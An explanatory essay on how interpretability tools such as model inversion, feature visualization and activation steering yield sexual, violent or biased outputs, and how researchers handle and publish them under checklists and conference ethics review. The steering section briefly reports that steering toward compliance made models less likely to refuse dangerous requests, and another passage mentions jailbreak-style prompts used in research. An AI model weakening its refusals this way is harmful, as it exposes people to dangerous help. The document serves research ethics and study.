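# Harmful Output from Interpretability Tools: How Researchers Handle and Publish It

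## How tools for looking inside models produce harmful material

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large set of examples, but nobody can read them and tell what the network has learned. Researchers therefore build interpretability tools to find out what a network represents internally. Many of these tools produce pictures or text, which are sometimes sexual, violent or stereotyped even though nobody asked for such material.

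In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) searched for the image that best matched the phrase "A beautiful landscape" according to CLIP. CLIP is a family of models, first released by OpenAI in 2021, that compares images with captions. The researchers ran the search three times from different random starting points, and a safety checker, a classifier that detects sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, flagged all three results.

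### Growing an image from noise

The search in that case was a model inversion, in which the researcher looks for an input whose internal representation matches a chosen target, such as a text prompt. A similar method, feature visualization, looks for an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, perhaps a single artificial neuron. The procedure is nearly the same for both. It begins with an image of random noise. The network processes the image, and the program scores how well the result fits the goal. The program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each pixel would raise the score, adjusts all the pixels accordingly while keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeats the process with the new image. Kazemi and colleagues ran 3,400 such steps for each image, beginning at a resolution of 64 and finishing at 224.

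In symbols, the program looks for the image x that will

maximize match(f(x), target) + R(x)

Here f is the trained network, or the part of it under study, and f(x) is what that part computes from the image. The match function gives a higher score the closer f(x) is to the target. With CLIP, both f(x) and the target are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image or a piece of text, and match is the cosine of the angle between them. When the goal is to excite one neuron, the score is the neuron's activation, and no separate target is needed. The last term, R(x), is a regularizer that favors images with the properties of natural pictures, usually by subtracting a penalty for extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighboring pixels.

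Without R, the search ends in what *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, calls a "neural network optical illusion", an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that never occur in real life but make the network respond strongly. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) attribute this to the number of possible images, which is so large that many will excite a neuron without resembling anything it learned to detect. Even with their own method, which is much less prone to this problem, they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was.

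Researchers have several ways to keep the search closer to ordinary pictures. They can penalize noise, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step so that only patterns robust to such changes remain. Nguyen and colleagues adjust the input to a second network, an image generator trained to produce natural-looking pictures, which limits the search to images the generator can produce. The pictures look far more realistic, but as Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL*, one can no longer tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. Görgün and colleagues also found that on modern, larger networks, the standard techniques without a generator still produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant features.

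The recipe works on features as well as single neurons. Features are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. *SALVE* (2025) isolates them with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the activity into many separate features, and then applies the recipe to them.

### The open_nsfw images

Yahoo's open_nsfw is a much simpler case than CLIP. Released in 2016, this classifier gives an image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be pornographic. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Gabriel Goh (2016) applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to the classifier, using a generator trained on images unrelated to Yahoo's. Goh maximized the score and obtained plainly pornographic images, which is unsurprising because Yahoo had trained the classifier on pornography.

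Minimizing the score was more instructive. The search produced hills, streams and pleasant scenery, even though the generator's random output, which looked mostly like abstract art, already scored low. Goh attributed this to the classifier's structure. Its score depends on the relative strength of two output neurons, one for unsuitable images and one for suitable ones, so minimizing it requires exciting the second neuron, which responds to countryside. Goh called this "likely an artifact of the negative examples", meaning the harmless pictures in the training set.

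Goh's explanation is plausible and fits Yahoo's disclosure, in the notes that accompany *open nsfw*, that editors labeled unsuitable images as positive examples and suitable ones as negative. But Yahoo withheld the dataset because of its nature, so outsiders can't count the landscapes in it. If Goh is right, the hills reflect whatever happened to distinguish the two sets of training images, rather than decency as such.

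Goh also combined open_nsfw with a network that recognizes places to search for images that scored highly on both, and showed the results beside tamer versions of the same scenes. The tame images of most scenes scored close to zero, but three of five desert images labeled safe for work scored between 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale where Yahoo treated anything above 0.8 as very probably pornographic. Goh does not discuss these scores. The pictures may contain something sexual, or smooth sand may look enough like skin to raise the score. Either way, a classifier's flag on a synthetic image is weaker evidence than the same flag on a photograph, and the landscape result from CLIP depends on such a flag.

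### Text from artificial inputs

Language models allow a different kind of experiment. These models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one, and represent each token by a vector called an embedding. Probing, in the broad sense, means feeding a model chosen inputs or internal vectors to learn what it associates with them, and the vectors don't have to belong to real tokens.

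In *Mapping the semantic void*, Matthew Watkins (2023) had GPT-J, an open language model, define random points in its embedding space. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, each embedded as a list of 4,096 numbers. Watkins put a random point where a token's embedding would normally go in a sentence beginning "A typical definition of" and let the model complete the sentence. The experiment covered 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the average embedding. Almost all real tokens lie at a distance of about 1. At the average itself, the model's definition was a person who is not a member of a group. Past distance 1, the definitions involved religious groups, royalty, discrimination and exclusion, along with small round objects and holes. Some of them defined a person by not belonging to a named religious minority. Beyond about 500, nearly all the definitions were about group membership.

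The prompts did not mention religion or exclusion. Watkins wondered whether the completions reflected a "primitive ontology", but admitted to having no explanation. They may not show how the model represents the world, because they depend at least partly on the wording of the prompt. When Watkins changed the prompt to begin with "According to the dictionary", the definitions nearest the average changed from persons outside groups to "to be" or "to become", even though the point in space was the same.

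*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes the same substitution in a more controlled way. A vector of internal activity from a language model replaces a token's embedding in a second copy of the model, which then writes a description of the vector. A third copy tries to rebuild the original vector from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. When the researchers skipped the preparatory training and used a plain copy of the model, the descriptions were nonsense, because the copy had not been trained on such vectors in that position. This result is also relevant to Watkins's experiment, since GPT-J had no training on points between or beyond its tokens.

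The descriptions contain false statements about the text under study at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat throughout training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, describes one that attributed a phrase about a white jacket to a text that did not contain it. Broad themes are more reliable than details, so the researchers read for themes and check them by other means. Violent or sexual details in these descriptions warrant the same suspicion as any other detail. Harmful material can also come from the text under study. One conversation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues display carries a content warning because it involves suicide and self-harm.

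### Steering

Steering leaves the input alone and changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The basic formula is

h' = h + αv

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer, v is a direction in that activity associated with some behavior or feature, α is the strength of the intervention, and h' is the altered activity that the rest of the model goes on to process. A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it. A common way to find v is to average the activity over prompts that express the behavior, do the same for prompts that suppress it, and subtract.

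Steering with v seldom changes only one behavior. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models and had another model grade the output for 67 behaviors. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, typically a shift of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, whereas random directions shifted the grades by only about 0.007. The effects aren't always symmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosure made it less thorough. The paper also cites earlier work in which steering toward harmless compliance or a style of output made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A researcher who is only adjusting style may therefore get harmful text. Researchers can anticipate some of these side effects, since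 the paper's forecasting method, which requires no steering, correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78 percent of those it flagged.

If α is too large, the model produces degenerate text that no longer reflects any behavior. Ong and colleagues had to find the range of α for each direction that kept the output coherent.

### Sought and unsought material

Goh deliberately produced sexual images, whereas Kazemi and colleagues write that they had not intentionally sought any. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) call harmful content "sought" when a study sets out to find it, as in research on hate speech, and "unsought" when researchers meet it while working on something else. They were writing about text datasets, but the distinction also applies fairly well to interpretability tools. Sought material tends to be denser and so riskier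 to handle, but researchers expect it and can prepare, whereas unsought material catches them unprepared.

A single project can move from finding harmful material by accident to producing it deliberately. The first flagged landscape was accidental, but a researcher who then repeats a prompt a hundred times to count the flagged images is seeking them, whatever the original purpose. Steering research can shift in a similar way. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steered models toward recognizing ambiguity, reports deriving no directions for harmful behavior but notes that the same mechanism could be used to produce it. The paper urges others to test for unintended side effects before putting steering into products.

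### Where an unsought output can come from

The simplest explanation for the flagged landscape is that CLIP's training data contained sexual images. Dataset contamination is the presence in training data of sexual, hateful, illegal or spam material that its makers did not intend to include. It is a real possibility for any model trained on pictures or text from the open web. Goh's experiment shows that a search can recover such material when the training data is known to contain it. But finding such material in a search's output does not prove that the model was trained on it. If the search uses a generator, the material may have been in the generator's training data instead.

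Contamination alone would also not explain why a landscape prompt would lead to such material, because the model would have to link the two. Such links need not make sense to a person. Nguyen and colleagues found that an image built to excite a lawn-mower neuron also contained grass, presumably because mowers and grass appear together in photographs. A model could similarly link an innocent phrase to sexual images if the two often appeared together on the web. A link between landscapes and pornography is not natural or inevitable, since Yahoo's classifier had, if anything, the opposite link, with landscapes at the far end of the scale from pornography.

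The search may also have left the range of normal inputs. All the tools described here carry this risk, and their users spend much of their effort limiting it, with regularizers for images, preparatory training for inserted vectors, and limits on α for steering. Outside that range, a network still produces an output, but the output may not correspond to anything in the training data. A safety checker might then flag an image because of a patch of color and texture that doesn't occur in any photograph.

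Finally, the researcher may have selected the striking cases, which need not be dishonest. *Feature Visualization* says it shows directions hand-picked for being interpretable, Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and Goh presented personal favorites. But a reader who sees only the memorable outputs cannot judge how common they are. If three landscapes out of three are flagged, the result is unlikely to be a fluke of the random start, but the reader still doesn't know how many other harmless prompts produced images that weren't flagged.

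Several of these causes can operate at once, and whoever finds the image has to decide what to do with it before knowing which ones produced it. Keeping the file preserves the evidence needed to find out, but deleting it spares colleagues from seeing it and, for some kinds of material, may be legally required. In a publication, the researcher can describe the image in words or show it, whole or blurred. The researcher can also report the finding to the model's developer, or withhold either the whole finding or just the prompts and code that would let readers make more such images.

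## The view that the outputs should be published

Some researchers publish what the tool produced, including the offensive parts. They argue that outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data, so the output of an interpretability tool may be their best evidence of what a model learned from it. Readers also need to see the evidence for a claim to judge it, and developers are unlikely to correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

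### The CLIP neurons

Gabriel Goh, who had earlier run the open_nsfw experiment, led the best-known study of this kind at OpenAI. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons near the end of the part of CLIP that processes images. For each neuron, the team looked at a feature visualization, the real images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. Many neurons responded to a subject in any form. One fired for spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man.

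Other neurons grouped things in prejudiced ways. One responded to words such as "terrorism", "attack", "Islam" and "Muslim", and to the Middle East on a world map. An immigration neuron responded to Latin America. In its announcement of the study, OpenAI also described a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compared it to photo-tagging incidents in other models that the company considered unacceptable. A "toxic" neuron responded to hate speech and sexual content.

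Goh and colleagues checked whether the link between terrorism and Islam was an illusion that came from looking at one neuron. They rendered words as images, recorded the activations a(w) of the whole layer for each word w, and subtracted the average ā over 10,000 English words:

e(w) = a(w) − ā

The subtraction removes whatever all pictures of black text on a white background have in common. The cosine between the resulting vectors for "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine of about 0.98, which looks much worse but mostly reflects the shared background. Readers can tell which number to believe only because the researchers gave both and explained the difference.

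The article begins its sections on people, emotions and regions with warnings. In each, the researchers describe their discussion as "descriptive and frank about what the model learned" from internet data, say that it is not an endorsement, and caution that the content may disturb some readers. The warning on regions also mentions stereotypes and colonialism. The placement is a little uneven, since the article mentions the toxic neuron before the first warning.

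They were frank because they saw neurons tied to sensitive topics as "a warning sign for a wide range of possible biases", including some that researchers are not alert to. A model might, for example, treat parents differently because a child's drawing is visible in the background. They did not claim that such a neuron makes a model prejudiced. The toxic neuron might even help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

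OpenAI published more than the article contained. It used Microscope, a public online catalog, to share feature visualizations, text visualizations and real example images for every neuron of one CLIP model, RN50x4. It also released that model's weights. The company was still deciding whether to release larger versions of CLIP, and hoped that outside exploration would inform the decision.

Microscope dates from April 2020, when The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) recommended it mainly for its dazzling images. OpenAI's page introducing the catalog was still online in August 2026 and linked to it. There is no public sign that OpenAI has removed the catalog or hidden any of its images, but the link doesn't prove that everything from 2021 is still there.

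### Evidence for people outside the company

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet (Fortune, 2021) but did not release the collection. Goh and colleagues searched millions of held-out images from the same source for the few that most excited or inhibited a neuron. Outsiders could run the released model on their own pictures, but they couldn't repeat that search.

Readers can do even less with a closed language model, because they don't have the weights either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The researchers based the label on several kinds of evidence. The training documents that activated the feature most were quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made the model answer like a comically evil villain. They also examined what activated the feature in a public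 collection of chats and in prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun those tests, so without the examples, readers would have to take the label on trust.

Companies also publish partial versions of their outputs. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million features and shared visualizations so that other researchers could explore them. The accompanying browser offered only 65,536 features and, according to a notice that the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, illustrated them with a public text collection "instead of our internal training dataset". Outsiders can use such a browser to see what a feature responds to in public text, but not which training documents produced it.

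### Biases that ordinary tests miss

A model can pass tests of its answers and still contain the associations those tests look for. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, cite earlier evidence of this as a reason to examine a model's internals. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used hospital discharge summaries to find the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black. One such feature also responded to mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use. They printed examples and found similar associations in larger models. A hospital that checked only a model's final answers could easily miss such associations.

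Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, published material that is more openly offensive. They looked for neurons associated with racial and ethnic groups in three open language models and listed the tokens that each neuron promoted most. The lists include words about slavery and colonization and a dated racial term that many readers find offensive. The researchers warn in the captions that some tokens reflect harmful stereotypes. In their ethical statement, they write that such work necessarily involves reporting sensitive content, and that they present it "to expose potential bias, not to amplify it".

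Their experiments give that reason some support. The researchers asked the models to infer a patient's race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. When they reversed the influence of neurons tied to explicit racial terms, the model classified about 80 percent of the misclassified cases correctly. But the most active group of neurons was not the most influential, and the researchers concluded that manipulating a small set of neurons could not fully control the bias.

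The researchers had to see the tokens to make this repair, but they did not have to publish them. Publication matters more when other people build on the model. OpenAI expected CLIP's biases to persist whether developers used the model as it was or trained it further, with effects that might be nearly invisible in use. Those developers need to know what to test for, and a phrase like "some problematic associations" is too vague to help them.

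Tumurchuluun and colleagues published their full list of stereotype-related features, describing it as a diagnostic aid and not an endorsement. They then switched the features off one at a time. For disability, this moved one model an average of 0.280 toward the stereotype on their bias measure and another model 0.090 away from it. A developer therefore can't tell from a feature's label whether removing the feature will help.

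An inoffensive catalog doesn't show that a model is unbiased, either. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering to show that a model's internal information about race could influence its mortgage decisions, yet a search with sparse autoencoders found no race-related features. The researchers suggest that the information was spread across many features. Someone browsing those features one by one would have found nothing wrong.

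### Checking for selective reporting

The argument that publishing outputs lets others check claims applies to any claim about a model's internals, offensive or not. OpenAI wrote in its introduction to *Microscope*, its catalog of neuron images, that having a link to every neuron allows "immediate scrutiny" of claims about that neuron. The code for making the images was already public, but visualizing a whole network could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors.

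Suppose a tool produces N outputs and a paper shows k harmful ones. If those k are genuine, all a reader can infer about the harmful share p is that

k/N ≤ p ≤ 1

Goh and colleagues report that 64 neurons, or 2.5 percent of the layer they studied in RN50x4, responded most strongly to geographic words, which implies that the layer has about 2,560 neurons. If a paper printed four disturbing examples from a layer of that size, readers would know that the harmful share was at least 0.16 percent, but not whether the four were the only ones or the mildest of hundreds. Publishing the full set would let critics count the harmful outputs. The count could also favor the developer if it showed that a paper had made rare outputs look typical.

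A random sample is a cheaper safeguard, and Goh and colleagues used one to estimate how many neurons they could interpret. Of 50 neurons, 76 percent had a clear meaning, 18 percent responded to several unrelated things, and 6 percent remained unexplained. A sample of that size works for common properties but not for rare ones. If four neurons in 2,560 are troubling, the chance that 50 random picks include at least one is

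1 − (1 − 50/2,560)⁴ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent.

The researchers were also open about selecting examples elsewhere. When they computed the text that best matched certain emotion neurons, they noted that the printed examples were "cherry picked from a set of 28".

Even an honest selection of the strongest examples can mislead. The researchers associated one neuron with East Africa, and the images that activated it most strongly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. The researchers then labeled more than 400 images from across the neuron's activation range, without knowing how strongly each had activated it. At medium activations, which are much more common, the neuron responded mostly to ethnicity. A paper that showed only the top images would have suggested that it responded mainly to national symbols.

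Redaction also creates a problem because a blurred image leaves the reader dependent on the label. Readers need to see the high-scoring desert pictures from the open_nsfw experiment to judge whether they contain anything sexual. Labels on text features can be just as unreliable. Neuronpedia, a public feature browser, has a page for a feature headed "sensitive topics". One explanation on the page describes questions about salary and income, while two others describe sexually explicit or intimate subjects. A reader who saw only the first would not know that the feature might concern sex. Neuronpedia hosts feature pages in general to speed up and support interpretability research, as its developers wrote when they made the site's code public.

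Publishing raw output also lets critics challenge how researchers interpret it. For example, people can dispute what GPT-J's strange definitions meant because Watkins published them along with the prompts.

### Whether vetted reviewers could do the checking

One reply is that a researcher could give the full set of outputs to a few trusted reviewers, who would report whether the paper described it fairly, so nobody else would have to look at it. Peer review already works somewhat like this, and Distill lists three anonymous reviews of the CLIP article.

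The reply succeeds for narrow questions. One trustworthy person could say whether the three flagged landscapes were sexual, and a few could verify a count. Vetted reviewers could also inspect confidential training data, which readers of the published outputs can't. For claims about what was in the data, that access would be more useful than any public catalog of neurons.

Open-ended questions are harder to delegate, because nobody knows in advance what expertise they require. Goh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's three Africa neurons differed in interesting ways, but said they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences. One visualization contained the word "Imbewu", which they learned was the name of a South African television drama. A small panel would probably have similar gaps, but a public catalog can reach someone who recognizes the word. Reviewers may also lack independence,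 because a company that chooses them and decides what they may report can limit what they find, although it also decides what goes into a public catalog.

The argument for publication has a weakness too, since making material available doesn't mean that anyone will examine it. OpenAI said Microscope's speed helped in discovering an unexpected kind of neuron, the high-low frequency detector, but its own researchers made the discovery. An outsider using the catalog to overturn a published claim would be much stronger evidence. For open models like RN50x4, critics with enough computing power could also generate the images themselves, so the catalog mainly saves them time. They can't do this for closed models, so the argument for full publication is stronger there.

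Even then, the offensive images need not appear in the article. Goh and colleagues illustrated the article with selected images and linked the neurons to their pages in Microscope, where critics could examine the rest without other readers having to see them.

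## The view that harmful examples should be kept to a minimum

Linking to offensive images instead of printing them is close to what Kirk and colleagues recommend for harmful text. They consider it untenable to avoid all research that risks harm, because harmful content is part of many datasets and of the world, and nobody can tackle it without describing it. But they write that the best way to reduce the risk is to give no examples. They say that authors who need an example to explain a method or motivate a problem should justify it and present it carefully.

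Kirk and colleagues therefore differ from supporters of publication mostly in wanting a reason to include an example rather than a reason to leave it out. They want researchers to follow the example of chemistry laboratories, where people work with poisonous gases and radioactive substances but follow safety protocols.

### Who is at risk

Kirk and colleagues distinguish three groups, which can overlap. One is the people represented in the data. A dataset can harm them by portraying them negatively too often or by hardly including them, and the harm is worst when the few portrayals of a group are hostile. Publishing a stereotype without context may also entrench it. With interpretability tools, this group includes anyone whose name or face appears in an output, even if the picture is synthetic.

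People who work with harmful material risk vicarious trauma, psychological harm from repeated exposure to other people's abuse or suffering. Annotators, who label data for a living, are especially exposed. Kirk and colleagues also mention researchers who name a topic by reading its most typical documents. Labeling a neuron or feature is much the same task, because someone has to look at the inputs that activate it most.

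Authors face further risks when they publish. A careless reader may mistake a quoted example for the author's opinion, and some authors are attacked for their work. An earlier paper by Kirk on gender bias in language models provoked a wave of misogynistic attacks on Twitter. After another team published a paper on online misogyny, opponents spread the authors' personal information, complained to their funders and filed information requests to waste their time. Kirk and colleagues advise authors to warn their employer before publishing, remove private contact details from the web, and be selective about interviews.

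The remaining group is the readers, including reviewers, who may find the examples distressing.

### Protecting people during the research

The advice for the research itself has five steps: brief, check in, limit, support and debrief. A team starts by discussing the project's aims and the material its members are likely to see. At least one member should have done such work before, or else the team should study earlier projects closely. Members check in with each other regularly and can give feedback individually and anonymously. They limit their exposure, for example by blurring images, or by writing their code with dummy data and using the harmful text only to train the model. They also need access to psychological support, and a laboratory that can't afford its own can refer people to university services or free resources. At the end, the whole team discusses what it would do differently.

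Most of this carries over to interpretability. Someone inverting a model can develop the code on harmless prompts, run a safety checker before opening any file, and first view flagged images blurred or in grayscale. Birhane had already led an audit of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, in which the auditors took turns viewing the worst material. They worked away from their laboratory so that nobody else would see their screens.

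### Presenting examples in print

For publication, Kirk and colleagues recommend four techniques inspired by journalism: preview, distance, disclaim and respect.

Previewing means placing a visible warning of what is coming at least a page before the first example. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that warnings can do harm, but expect the benefits to outweigh it. Distancing means making it obvious, even to someone skimming, that the example does not express the authors' views. Authors can print few examples, set them in gray, watermark them, or replace group names and slurs with placeholders. Placeholders keep the grammar of a hateful sentence without aiming it at anyone.

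Disclaiming means giving the source of the material and correcting any false claims in it. Respect covers the dignity and privacy of the people in the data. Authors remove names, blur identifying pictures and avoid repeating the data's pejorative terms as if they were neutral descriptions. In the LAION-400M audit, the authors blurred the offensive images and moved them to an appendix, after a blank page, so that readers could decide whether to look.

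HarmCheck, a checklist in the same paper, turns this advice into questions. Authors write a short statement under five headings. The first covers risks and protective steps during the research, and the other four each cover one publication technique. The heading for disclaimers is optional because it matters most for misinformation. Kirk and colleagues want the checklist to start a discussion about risk rather than serve as a compliance form.

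HarmCheck is meant for researchers who deliberately study harmful content, so it only partly covers tools that produce such content unexpectedly. Its main advice for unexpected content is that whoever builds a dataset should audit it before releasing it. This comes too late for a researcher examining somebody else's finished model, and nobody can be briefed on content that no one expects. But once others have published similar cases, researchers can anticipate the content. Anyone who now inverts a model trained on loosely filtered web images can expect some sexual output and prepare as if they were looking for it.

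### HarmCheck applied to the CLIP inversion paper

Kazemi and colleagues did not include a HarmCheck statement in their 2024 paper. The table shows how its questions apply to what they published.

| HarmCheck question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the authors identify specific risks and who faces them? | Partly |
| Do they describe how they protected the people doing the work? | No |
| Is there a clear warning at least a page before the first harmful example? | Yes |
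| Do individual sections, tables or figures have their own warnings? | Only in captions |
| Can readers tell the harmful examples from the authors' own words? | Yes |
| Are the examples less prominent than the surrounding text? | No |
| Is the origin of the material clear? | Yes |
| Do the authors correct false or harmful claims? (optional) | No |
| Have they kept slurs to a minimum? | No |
| Have they removed or blurred identifying details? | No |

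The warning is the best part of how Kazemi and colleagues handle explicit material. It comes straight after the abstract, four pages before the first explicit figures, and mentions sexually explicit images and language, pornography and gender bias. But readers can easily miss it. The 2024 online program of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lists the abstract without the warning. Readers of the full paper who skip the section on unsuitable images will also still see partial nudity in the figures on gender bias.

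The warning covers only the risk to readers. The authors ran a safety checker on 100 images for each of nine celebrity names in three models and counted the images it flagged, so nobody had to look at all 2,700. They do not present this as a way of protecting anyone, or mention any other precaution. By contrast, *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous knowledge in language models, reports in its ethics section that two annotators saw harmful requests, and states what the requests were about.

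The paper puts some distance between readers and the harmful examples by placing them in labeled figures and tables, and the authors state that they did not intentionally seek such images. But they set some of the offensive words in bold, which makes them more conspicuous, and print long lists of words for individual celebrities where a few would have made the point. They do not mention blurring any of the figures.

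The authors mask words inconsistently. In one list of 20, they put asterisks in a single swear word but print several ethnic slurs in full. Elsewhere they mask the same word with asterisks in one table and a dash in another. Such inconsistency is common. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (Nozza and Hovy, 2022) surveyed 150 papers from 2021 that contained profanities and found that authors masked different letters from one paper to the next, and sometimes masked the same word in two ways within a paper. Fewer than 20 percent of the papers warned readers about offensive content.

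The most serious failing is that Kazemi and colleagues name the celebrities, describe the images made from their names as completely recognizable, and report how many images the checker flagged for each person. Labels such as "actor 1" would have worked just as well for comparing women with men, and the authors could have given the names privately to anyone who wanted to repeat the test. They also could have stated that the images are invented and reveal nothing about the people themselves. HarmCheck's question about false claims is optional, but a fabricated sexual image of a real person is a good reason to answer it.

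*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a closely related subject, AI-made sexual images of real people on the website 4chan, with more care. The researchers shared their data with nobody outside the team and told team members in advance that they would see explicit material. They mention one celebrity's case, on the grounds that the press had covered it widely.

Under HarmCheck, stating that the images were unsought only serves to distance the authors from the content. The statement also doesn't cover the celebrity counts, which came from a deliberate search, so the checklist applies to them in full.

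The checklist also has no question about released code, which may matter more than any of the figures. Kazemi and colleagues published code that lets others check the findings, but also make images from names that the paper never mentions. In *DANGERLENS*, the researchers kept the complete harmful outputs as controlled research material, and they recommend access controls, logging, rules on how long to keep the files, and institutional review. A checklist for interpretability tools would need a section on releasing code and handling harmful outputs.

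### The ACL checklist and ethics review

HarmCheck is voluntary, but the main conferences have compulsory rules that partly overlap with it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), requires authors to complete a checklist on responsible research. They must state whether they discussed the potential risks of their work and whether they checked their data for offensive content or details that identify people. If they used annotators, they must also state whether they reported the instructions and any warnings the annotators received.

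Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. But the organizers reject a paper without review if it systematically lacks both the information and the reasons. None of the questions is about how authors displayed offensive examples or protected themselves. The checklist recommends several standards for documenting data and models, but not HarmCheck.

Answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist have recently become public. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at that conference and later ACL conferences include the completed checklist, and incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Readers can therefore compare an author's promises with the paper.

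Some papers also go through a separate ethics review. Reviewers and the editors who oversee them can flag a paper and should explain why. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reports that most flags come without an explanation. It advises against flagging a paper merely because its topic is sensitive or it lacks an ethics section. A dataset that exposed annotators to potentially traumatizing material may justify a review of the safeguards.

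Ethics chairs screen the flags and send the serious cases to an ethics reviewer. In the past, about 4 percent of submissions received a full ethics review, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, the reviewer must connect each problem to the association's code of ethics and suggest a remedy.

The reviewer looks for risks of harm beyond the field's current norms. This is a weak standard for how papers present examples, because the norms are lax. If most papers have no warning and many leave slurs unmasked, as in the 2021 survey, a paper with no warning and unmasked slurs is within the norms.

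Bender (2024) describes a process with three possible recommendations: accept the paper, reject it on ethical grounds, or accept it on condition that the authors fix specified problems. In the last case, the ethics committee checks the final version. Conditional acceptance suits presentation problems because authors can quickly mask a word or blur a figure.

### NeurIPS and FAccT

The NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics covers pay and consent, privacy, discrimination, harassment and the release of risky models, among other things. Reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who manage the reviews, can flag a paper for a possible violation. The review form lists eight categories of major concern, including privacy and consent, discrimination, and deception and harassment. None covers distress to readers or researchers. A reviewer troubled by the named celebrities in the CLIP paper could use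 the privacy category, but one troubled by explicit figures that show no identifiable person would have to interpret another category broadly.

NeurIPS tells speakers to avoid sexual, racial or otherwise offensive text and images and, because the boundary is often unclear, to use only material they are sure is appropriate. The flagged landscapes would therefore be a poor choice for a slide, even though the paper contains them.

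Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS can only comment on a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific merit. NeurIPS (2026) says in a call for ethics reviewers that such rejections are rare and that the process is not disciplinary or punitive. In past cases, the organizers gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The organizers do not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors can choose whether to publish the ethics review.

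Violating the code can have harsher consequences. The conference has a hotline for reporting violations and can investigate even after publication. It may withdraw a paper's published status, inform the authors' institutions, share the authors' identities with other conferences, or impose sanctions at future meetings.

FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has a similar procedure. A reviewer ticks a box and describes the concern, then the program chairs check it and may bring in extra reviewers with relevant expertise. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends a separate ethics committee rather than leaving ethics review to ordinary reviewers or area chairs, since a committee can include experts on privacy, human subjects and philosophy. The committee still depends on ordinary reviewers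 to notice the problem first.

### Whether flags change anything

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers flagged at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The researchers found later versions of 446 rejected or withdrawn papers and compared them with the originals. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they discussed it. They had changed their methods or procedures in only the remaining 76, or 17 percent.

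Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, and the next conference's reviewers might not notice it.

These results are poor for research practice. They are less discouraging for the rules on presentation, because authors more readily change the text, such as by adding a warning or a more careful description. Even so, nearly half the resubmissions showed no change. The study leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have had to meet conditions, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

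### Preprints and forum posts

Much interpretability research reaches readers before these checks or without them. NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint, a public version of a paper that reviewers have not yet approved. Explicit figures can therefore circulate for months before an ethics reviewer sees them, and an early version may stay online after the authors correct the final one. The rules are less clear for workshops, where researchers often present early findings. ACL recommends applying the same ethical guidelines to them, but says that whether its ethics committees should also review workshop papers needs clarification.

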